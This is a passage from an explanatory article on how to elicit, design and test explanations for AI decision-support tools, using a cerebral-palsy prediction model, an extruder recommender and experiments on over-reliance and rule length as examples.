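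The team then spent three days observing how clinicians reached their conclusions. Three of the clinicians disagreed about an infant. The one who saw signs of cerebral palsy replayed ten seconds of the video, pointing and making questioning noises, and after the third replay the other two agreed with her. None of them had put into words what they were looking at. The developers thought the software could likewise point to a part of the video worth watching again.

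For Infant 3, the application now had a graph showing the risk for each five-second window of the video. The clinicians were confident that the infant was healthy, but the model gave a total risk of 8%, and Hanne wondered why it wasn't 0 or 1%. The graph rose in the last 30 seconds, so she and a colleague watched those again and noticed a clenched fist and the position of a foot. A clenched fist can be a sign of cerebral palsy, but they considered it a coincidence when nothing else was wrong. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," Hanne said.

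For most of the infants, the clinicians consulted the graph and broadly agreed with the model. But for infant 8, the model estimated the risk at 76%, while the clinicians had judged it to be low. Hanne's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements more formally, and the infant did poorly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs, but they decided to monitor the infant more closely.

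Hanne later explained that she would be accountable for the final decision, and that the graph let her judge each prediction for herself. This surprised the developers, who had expected clinicians to want technical explanations of the model. Several realised that they had wanted those explanations themselves, because they felt responsible for the predictions.

### What the graph left out

The graph took little work to make because the model already produced the numbers. Groos, Adde and colleagues (2022) describe the model in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Method to Predict Cerebral Palsy*. Software tracks 19 points on the infant's body, which turns the video into a moving stick figure. For each five-second window, 70 versions of the model estimate the risk, and the median of their estimates becomes the window's score. The median of the window scores is the infant's overall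 score. Groos and colleagues had already published similar graphs for two infants. The team learned from its observations which of the available numbers clinicians could use.

The same description casts doubt on what Hanne learned from infant 3. The 19 points include the wrists and ankles but no fingers or toes, so the model had no direct information about a clenched fist. Its output may have depended on how the arm moved, or on something else.

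The high scores at the end also explain less of the total than they seem to. If the windows don't overlap, a three-minute video has 36, and six of those fall in the last 30 seconds. Because the total is a median, it would have been the same whether those six scored 40% or 90%. The answer to "why 8% and not 1%?" is therefore mostly in the rest of the video, which Hanne had less reason to watch again.

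Sporsem and colleagues warn in general terms that clinicians may project their own reasoning onto the system and feel that they understand it. Clinicians may then trust it too much, or assume they have missed something whenever it disagrees with them.

Hanne's reaction to infant 8 was reasonable, but the model could easily have been wrong. In a test on 139 infants, it identified 15 of the 21 who had cerebral palsy and wrongly flagged seven of the other 118. At those rates, in a clinic where one infant in ten has the condition, about 57% of the infants it flags would have it. Its accuracy was 91%, compared with 86% for trained observers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

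Doctors typically diagnose cerebral palsy when a child is 12 to 24 months old, so nobody at the three-month examination could know who was right about infant 8. Sporsem and colleagues studied whether clinicians trusted and used the graph, and their results don't show that it made assessments more accurate.

### Knowledge that is hard to put into words

Sporsem and colleagues attribute the failure of direct questions to tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot fully describe. The clinicians could recognise a worrying movement, but they replayed the video to get a colleague to recognise it too. If they couldn't describe the movement to each other, they could hardly tell a developer how software should describe it. The graph avoided this problem because it showed them where to look, and they could then recognise the movement themselves.

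The researchers propose a new category, "evaluative requirements", for features of this kind. An evaluative requirement specifies what evidence a system must show, and what users must be able to do with it, so that they can form and test their own hypotheses and compare the system's output with their own assessment. The idea builds on earlier work by Tim Miller, who argued that decision aids should help people weigh hypotheses instead of recommending an answer and defending it. (The paper calls these requirements non-functional in one place and functional in another. Either way, a programmer needs to know what to build.)

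For the extruder, an evaluative requirement might be that an operator can enter a different speed and see its predicted pressure next to the one for the recommended speed. In the toy model, suppose the software recommends 42 rpm and she would have chosen 44. The screen would show 127 bar for 42 rpm and about 132 bar for 44. She could then open past runs at similar speeds and decide which figure to believe. This would give her more information to judge with than a sentence defending 42 rpm.

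This checking takes time. Clinicians had to watch parts of the video again, and an operator in window production may be running several lines at once. Users also need a judgement of their own to compare with the system's, which novices may not have. Sporsem and colleagues leave open what novices would need.

### Did interviews fail, or only these questions?

The hospital study is good evidence that asking experts to specify explanations for an unfamiliar system can fail, but it is much weaker evidence against interviews in general, because the developers had no structured template and little training in interviewing. One of them later summarised the approach as going to a clinician and asking, "What are you looking for?" If they had asked about the last time two clinicians disagreed over an infant, they might well have learned that the clinicians replayed the video together.

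According to the earlier version of the paper, the early conversations still taught the developers about the clinicians' work and gave them hypotheses to test. The breakthrough with infant 2 also came from something Hanne said. She could express the need well once she saw a prediction she didn't like. The timing of the question seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice between asking and watching.

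The study also covered just one clinic with three clinicians, and most of the published reactions are Hanne's. She saw each prediction after making her decision, so she always had her own assessment to compare it with. A clinician who saw the prediction first might use the graph differently, or look only for signs that confirmed the prediction. Two of the paper's co-authors had also been informants, and one of them may benefit financially if the system reaches the market. Two other authors collected and analysed the data to reduce the risk of bias.

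Sporsem and colleagues see a clear tension between their results and those of an earlier study by Obaidi and colleagues, which found interviews the most efficient of three methods. But the two studies measured different things. Obaidi and colleagues counted distinct needs per hour, so an interview that produced a dozen needs would have scored well even if nobody ever used the resulting explanations, while 73 hours of observation that led to one graph would score very poorly. The interviewees at the German consulting company had also just used the software they were discussing, whereas the Norwegian clinicians first had to imagine theirs.

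An older review, *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006), combined the results of experiments on elicitation and also concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. Thinking aloud tended to do worse. Davis and colleagues found no significant benefit from intermediate representations, which are the models and other aids that analysts produce as they work. This is consistent with the failure of the mock-ups in Norway. They call their conclusions preliminary because most of the experiments had not been repeated. The review also predates nearly all research on explaining AI.

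Research on how surgeons teach suggests that how much experts can say depends heavily on the type of interview. Experts leave things out because much of what they know has become automatic, according to *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014). In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures*, surgeons who described an operation from memory omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps. One surgeon interviewed with methods designed to draw out such decisions gave a more complete and accurate description than they did. Those who worked from memory left out less when they made heavy use of instruments and visual aids to act out the operation.

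A good interview can recover some tacit knowledge, particularly if the expert has something to handle. But experts can probably list the steps of an operation more easily than the features that make a movement worrying. Even a full description of how someone works doesn't specify what a screen should show.

### Some people would rather try the system

The interviews for the Stakeholder Playbook produced something close to an evaluative requirement without any observation. One of the 18 professionals described changing an input to see what happened, then doing a separate analysis to check the tool's answer. This person was drawing on experience with real tools, which the Norwegian clinicians didn't have.

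Only about half of the participants always wanted explanations or needed better ones, although Hoffman and colleagues had expected everyone to want them. Several participants preferred to "poke around" in a system and see how it behaved in different situations. Many were more interested in the data than in the model's workings, and only three explicitly said they wanted to know how the AI worked.

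A person who answers "no" to "Do you want explanations?" may prefer to experiment. An interviewer can ask, "How would you find out whether to trust it?" If an operator says she would try a few speeds and watch the pressure, a way to try speeds safely on the screen may be more useful to her than a written explanation.

### Can a sensor detect the need?

If people can't say when they will need an explanation, signals from their bodies might show it. Deters, Droste and Schneider had nine people wear a sensor watch while working in Excel. Three of the tasks were meant to cause trouble: rotating text by 45 degrees, making a chart that came out differently from the one in the instructions, and creating a pivot table without being told what that was.

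The researchers searched screen recordings for long pauses, odd mouse movements and mistakes, and identified 12 moments when somebody needed an explanation. They then checked whether the watch had registered anything at those moments. Heart rate and skin temperature did not help identify them. Changes in blood volume coincided with seven of the 12 moments, but 73% of the changes occurred when nobody seemed to need an explanation. Only 32% of the peaks in skin conductance, which rises with stress, were false alarms, but the peaks coincided with just five of the 12 moments, and four people had none.

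Deters and her co-authors suggest pooling data from many users, because several people are unlikely to have a false alarm at the same point. This would be difficult at a plant with ten operators. Heat and physical exertion, both common on factory floors, also raise skin conductance.

The recordings showed no need for an explanation in the pivot-table task, although the researchers had chosen a term that participants probably didn't know. Participants may have followed the instructions without understanding the term. Nobody asked them, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they needed an explanation but didn't show it.

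The survey of 66 people by Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues suggests that observers would miss some kinds of need more than others. Participants described a recognisable behaviour, such as going back and forth between screens, for over 80% of their needs about how to operate software and about 90% of their needs about how the software behaves. The share was below 30% for needs about unfamiliar terms and concepts, and one in 11 for privacy. An operator may wonder who can see that she ignored a recommendation, but she will probably just carry on working, so interviewers still have to ask about such needs.

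### Adding a prototype session to the seven questions

Interviewees at REHAU saw slides with example rules, but no recommendation for a line they knew. Heider and colleagues acknowledge that interviewees may not have mentioned every requirement. A team could add a prototype session between the first interview and the final requirements. The following version is an untested suggestion that combines the hospital's approach with the template.

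The team replays five or six past production runs on a screen, which puts no product at risk. For each run, the operator writes down the setting she would choose, then sees the software's recommendation without reasons. The interviewer says as little as possible and notes what she asks, what she looks at and whether she changes her mind. If she asks why, a process engineer can type an answer.

Deters, Reinhardt and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which users could request an explanation at any point in a program, and the researchers counted the explanations users opened. Opening an explanation takes some effort, so people are less likely to request one just because it is available. Writing explanations for a whole program is usually too much work, but it is manageable for six runs.

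The team should deliberately include runs where operators disagree with the system. In Norway, the clinicians' view differed clearly from the model's for only two of the nine infants, and the developers learned a great deal from those two cases. If the same share of runs produced a disagreement, four runs picked at random would have only about a 63% chance of including one. But a set chosen for disagreements can't show how often operators will want explanations in an ordinary week.

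The session can also make several of the seven questions easier to answer:

| Question | What to try or watch for |
|---|---|
| Q1, how much explanation | Which recommendations make the operator ask for reasons, and when she stops reading |
| Q2, differences within a role | Whether two operators ask different things about the same run |
| Q3, number of rules | Whether a process engineer can work out a prediction from models with 5, 15 and 30 rules |
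| Q4 and Q6, form of the rules | Whether the engineer can tell if a rule applies, and what one more rpm would do |
| Q5, reasons for a boundary | Whether anyone asks why the prediction jumps at a certain speed |
| Q7, training | Whether doubts about a recommendation lead to questions about the data |

Q5 would be especially interesting to test this way, because the people at REHAU who saw no need for such reasons had not seen a prediction jump, as it does in the toy model when the speed passes 50 rpm.

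Afterwards, the interviewer can compare what the operator did with what she said in the first interview. If she asked for two sentences but spent the session opening past runs, the team should ask her about the difference before making either a requirement. The team then adds one explanation to the prototype and repeats the session with new runs, as the hospital team did from one infant to the next. These sessions show which explanations she uses, but the team needs an experiment to find out whether they improve her decisions.

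Sporsem and colleagues leave open whether such a session needs a fully trained model. Before one exists, the process engineer could write the recommendations too, which would take little work and let the team start early. But an engineer's mistakes will probably look familiar to an operator, while a model may recommend something no engineer would consider, and she could ask quite different questions about that.

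## Does the explanation people ask for help them decide better?

An operator who answers yes to "Would this help you?" may mean that she likes the explanation, understands it, would consult it during a shift, or would make better decisions with it. Her choice between samples shows which explanation she likes. To show that she understands it, she has to use it, for example to work out a prediction. A log of clicks shows how often she consults it. To find out whether it improves her decisions, somebody has to check the decisions she makes with and without it against the right answers.

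One outcome doesn't guarantee the next. The Norwegian clinicians used their graph, but nobody knew whether it made their assessments more accurate.

### Preferring the less useful version

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked people online whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. Each person judged 24 plates. Most also saw advice from a simulated AI that was right 75% of the time. Of the 102 people in the analysis, 65 saw explanations too, which listed the ingredients the AI had recognised for half of the plates and showed four plates it had classed as similar for the other half.

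| | List of ingredients | Similar plates |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this version | 63% | 37% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was right | 81% | 78% |
| Answered correctly when the AI was wrong | 48% | 63% |

Participants felt they understood both versions about equally well, but the pictures made mistakes easier to catch. In one case, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the pictures could see the error. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists too much work to check and went along with the advice.

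The preferred version may still be the right choice. At these rates, people would get about 74% of answers right with the pictures and 73% with the lists. If the AI were right more than about 83% of the time, people would do better with the lists, because they followed correct advice slightly more often with them. That three-point difference was not statistically significant. A plant would also have to consider how much damage each kind of mistake does.

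In a second experiment, 183 people had to predict what the AI would answer. They scored 64% with both versions, but this time 62% preferred the pictures. So a comprehension exercise can reverse people's preferences without predicting how well they will decide.

The researchers also asked 11 people to think aloud while making the original decisions, and eight of them preferred the pictures. Talking about the explanations may have made them think harder than they otherwise would have. A team running a prototype session should therefore let operators do some runs in silence.

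### How much do extra rules matter?

In Q3, people say how many rules would be too many. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, tested the effect of longer rule sets. Their rules described the food or medicine that suited imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants predicted a recommendation, checked one, or worked out whether a change in the situation would make a difference. The researchers recruited 900 people but analysed the answers of only 367, mostly because the others had failed the practice questions. Of those 367, 128 took part in the two experiments on length.

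Rule sets had 2, 5 or 10 lines. Each extra line added about one second to the time people took to reach a correct answer, and length had no significant effect on accuracy. In separate experiments, each newly defined concept added about six seconds. (The text reports a significant effect of length only for the food rules, but the p-values in the paper's table point to the medicine rules.)

By these figures, shortening a list from ten rules to four saves about as much time as removing one unfamiliar term. Interviewers should therefore ask about the words in a rule as well as the number of rules. In the experiments on length, people also took 14 to 21 seconds longer to work out the effect of a change than to make a prediction, and they made more mistakes. An operator deciding whether to slow the screw has to work out the effect of a change.

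This is only indirect evidence about the extruder. Participants mainly had to find the line that applied, whereas the extruder model averages the predictions of several rules. Participants were also told to put accuracy before speed. An operator running the extruder may not take the extra seconds, and longer lists could then lead to more mistakes.

### Longer rules can look more convincing

Q4 and Q6 are about the form of individual rules, including how long they should be. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz et al., 2018) reports 1,002 judgements on 158 pairs of rules. Participants compared a short rule with a longer one that covered a similar number of cases, and said which seemed more plausible. For example, one rule classified a mushroom as edible if it smelled of anise, while the alternative listed its gill size, stalk surface, number of rings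 and spore colour.

People tended to prefer longer rules about mushrooms and about the quality of life in cities. The correlations between length and plausibility were 0.37 and 0.20 respectively, on a scale from −1 to 1. Length made no clear difference for rules about traffic accidents or films.

Some people may have misread "and". In everyday speech, "friends and colleagues" usually means everyone in either group, but in a rule, every condition joined by "and" has to hold, so each extra condition can only narrow the rule. When the researchers screened out people who misunderstood "and", the preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but remained for mushrooms, at 0.28.

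Fürnkranz and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which medical experts rejected rules for being too short. A process engineer might ask for more inputs because a rule with only three seems too short. Preferring the longer rule doesn't show that anyone can use it, so the interviewer could have the engineer apply both versions to the same past run.

### Seeing the formula can hide a mistake

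Knowing a model's formula should help people notice its mistakes. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. One group had no model, and the other four saw a model that used either two or eight features, with its formula either visible or hidden. For nearly all the apartments, the two models made the same prediction after rounding, so only the presentation differed. The researchers chose the apartments for this reason.

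People who saw the formula with two features were best at guessing what the model would predict. They also said they were a quarter of a point more confident in it, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the hidden model with eight features. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely. On ordinary apartments, everyone would have done better on average by accepting the model's price.

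The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three of them. People who could see this formula corrected the price less than people who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where people wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model. It happened again in a fourth, except when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

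The researchers think the visible numbers distracted people from the odd layout. If so, a rule with a simple formula may satisfy Q6 and still do little to help an operator catch a bad recommendation. A warning that few past runs resemble the current one might help her more. Asking her to choose a setting before she sees the recommendation could also help, though it would take time on every run.

### What the newer evidence adds

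Later research has mostly confirmed that explanations add little on average. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options. People who had AI advice with explanations outperformed people with no help by 0.52 standard deviations, but outperformed people with the advice alone by only 0.09 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). When Haag left out the studies with a high risk of bias, the 0.09 gain fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. With a standard deviation of 11.5 percentage points, as in the used-car experiment described below, a gain of 0.09 is about one percentage point.

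Researchers can easily credit an explanation with an improvement that came from the AI's prediction. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports that AI predictions made people more accurate and that adding explanations had no significant effect. Without a group that saw only predictions, the researchers would have concluded that the explanations worked.

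But averages can hide useful explanations. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two experiments. In one, people judged whether texts were deceptive, and all three kinds of explanation improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether texts were positive or negative, and explanations made little difference because people could already see most of what they contained. By that standard, telling an operator which past runs led to a recommendation is more promising than telling her that a faster screw raises the pressure.

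Practitioners who use diagnostic systems that combine images and other data had asked to see what the AI concluded from each source, so that they could apply their own expertise. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this kind of explanation by having 240 people judge whether used cars were overpriced. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, which was right 75% of the time. Half also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the specifications.

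| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was right | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Overrode the AI when it was wrong | 41.9% | 35.8% |

The separate verdicts made people more likely to follow the AI whether it was right or wrong. Overall accuracy rose by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Written explanations, tested separately, improved accuracy slightly but didn't help people tell good advice from bad either. The group with both features got 66.9% of its answers right, less than the AI on its own.

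The separate verdicts had this effect when they agreed. People took agreement as a sign that the AI was right, although the researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement didn't indicate this. In a real system, it might. Still, an operator who sees that rules A and B predict similar pressures could make the same mistake, since two rules trained on the same faulty readings can both be wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for the AI's reliability.

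*Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) reports a 200-person experiment that may help explain why people follow bad advice. Participants judged whether cars were worth more than $15,000, and about half saw which features had influenced the AI. These explanations made the AI seem more transparent. Allowing for other factors, people who found the AI transparent were less likely to abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. But they also trusted it more and held it more responsible for the decision, and both were associated with more of these mistakes. On balance, perceived transparency was associated with slightly more mistakes. The links with mistakes are correlations, so they don't prove that trust or a shift of responsibility caused them.

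### Why stated needs still matter

One reply is that people have to use a system before it can help them. In the experiment with plates of food, people got 46% of answers right without AI, 68% with advice alone and 74% with explanations. Suppose half the operators at a plant would use an assistant without explanations, and 80% would use one with them. At the experiment's success rates, the plant would get 57% of decisions right without explanations and about 68% with them. If only half used the assistant with explanations, the figure would be 60%, so most of the gain comes from more people using it.

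The adoption rates are invented, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did not study adoption, though they raise the same possibility. The argument also assumes that the advice is better than what people would do without it. If the advice is worse, an attractive explanation leads more people to make worse decisions.

People also want reasons for purposes that a test of accuracy doesn't measure. The refused loan applicant needs reasons in order to challenge the decision, and the loan officer needs them in order to justify it. Giving the applicant reasons could be worthwhile even if doing so doesn't change the officer's decisions.

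A readable model may help engineers even where it doesn't help operators. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues could design their misleading apartments because they could see how much the model added to the price for each bathroom. A process engineer studying the whole extruder model might find a similar flaw before anyone on the line encounters it. The experiment didn't test this use, although it was one of the main things process engineers at REHAU wanted.

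Finally, most participants in these experiments were not experts. Mishra and colleagues excluded car dealers and appraisers. An operator who knows her machine might spot a bad recommendation that a stranger would accept. But she might also have less to learn from an explanation, and Mishra and colleagues cite a study of clinical imaging in which more detailed output helped less experienced people most. The lack of experts is a good reason to test with operators, but we can't infer from it how they would respond.

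### A test of the four-rule limit

Suppose the team has made Interviewee A's limit of about four matching rules a requirement because it expects operators to decide better with fewer rules. The following is a rough sketch of a test that, like the prototype session, replays past production runs.

The team first trains one model with the limit and one without, then counts how often more than four rules match in the second. If this almost never happens, the limit hardly matters and the team doesn't need to run an experiment. Otherwise, the team chooses 48 runs in which at least eight rules match and both models predict the same pressure to the nearest bar. Each prediction implies whether the pressure will stay within tolerance, and the team chooses the runs so that this is correct in 36 and wrong in 12.

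Each operator judges all 48 runs, 16 in each of three conditions:

- the prediction alone
- the prediction with four matching rules
- the prediction with all the matching rules

Every set of 16 contains four wrong predictions. The team rotates the sets among operators so that each run appears equally often in each condition. For each run, the operator first gives her own answer, then sees the screen and gives a final one. She works in silence and doesn't learn the right answers until the end.

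The main measure is how often she accepts a wrong prediction. The team also records how often she accepts a correct one, how many of her final answers match the production records, and how often she switches from a right answer to a wrong one. The team waits until the end to ask which display she prefers, so that the question can't influence her decisions.

The number of operators depends on the smallest difference worth finding. In the used-car experiment, people accepted roughly 60% of wrong verdicts. Suppose the plant would keep the limit if it reduced this to 45%, a difference as large as the one between lists and pictures in the food experiment. For a comparison within the same people, with the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, the approximate formula is:

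number of people = 7.84 × variance ÷ difference²

The variance of one person's difference between the two conditions, with four wrong predictions in each, is (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ 4, or about 0.122. With this variance, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.122 ÷ 0.15², or about 43 people, and a correction for small samples raises this to 45. The calculation assumes that answers are independent and that the limit affects everyone about equally. If it helps some operators much more than others, the team will need more people.

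With ten operators, the test could reliably detect only a difference of about 35 points or more. The company could pool operators from several plants that run similar lines. Detecting a gain of one percentage point in overall accuracy, the typical benefit in Haag's analysis, would take about 2,000 people, so even 45 would be far too few.

The team should decide in advance what each result would mean:

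| Result | What happens to the requirement |
|---|---|
| With four rules, operators accept clearly fewer wrong predictions and about as many correct ones | Keep the limit, if the model remains accurate enough |
| Four rules and all the rules give similar results, and the confidence interval excludes a 15-point benefit | Drop the limit as a way to improve decisions |
| With four rules, operators accept more predictions of both kinds | Don't justify the limit as a safeguard; try a warning about unusual runs |
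| Operators do as well with the prediction alone | Make the rules optional, unless someone needs them for another purpose |

With 45 people, the confidence interval would extend about 10 points either way. A measured benefit of 8 points would not show whether the explanation helps, because the true benefit could be zero or more than 15 points.

Even if the limit does help, the team still has to check whether it makes the model wrong more often. The experiment can't show this because it uses runs where both models agree. Suppose the limited model is right in 75% of runs, operators accept 75% of correct predictions with either model, and the limit reduces their acceptance of wrong ones from 60% to 45%. They would then judge 70% of runs correctly. Without the limit, they would match that only if the model were right in about 86% of runs. If the unlimited model is more accurate than that on the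 plant's own records, the team should drop the limit, even if every operator prefers four rules.
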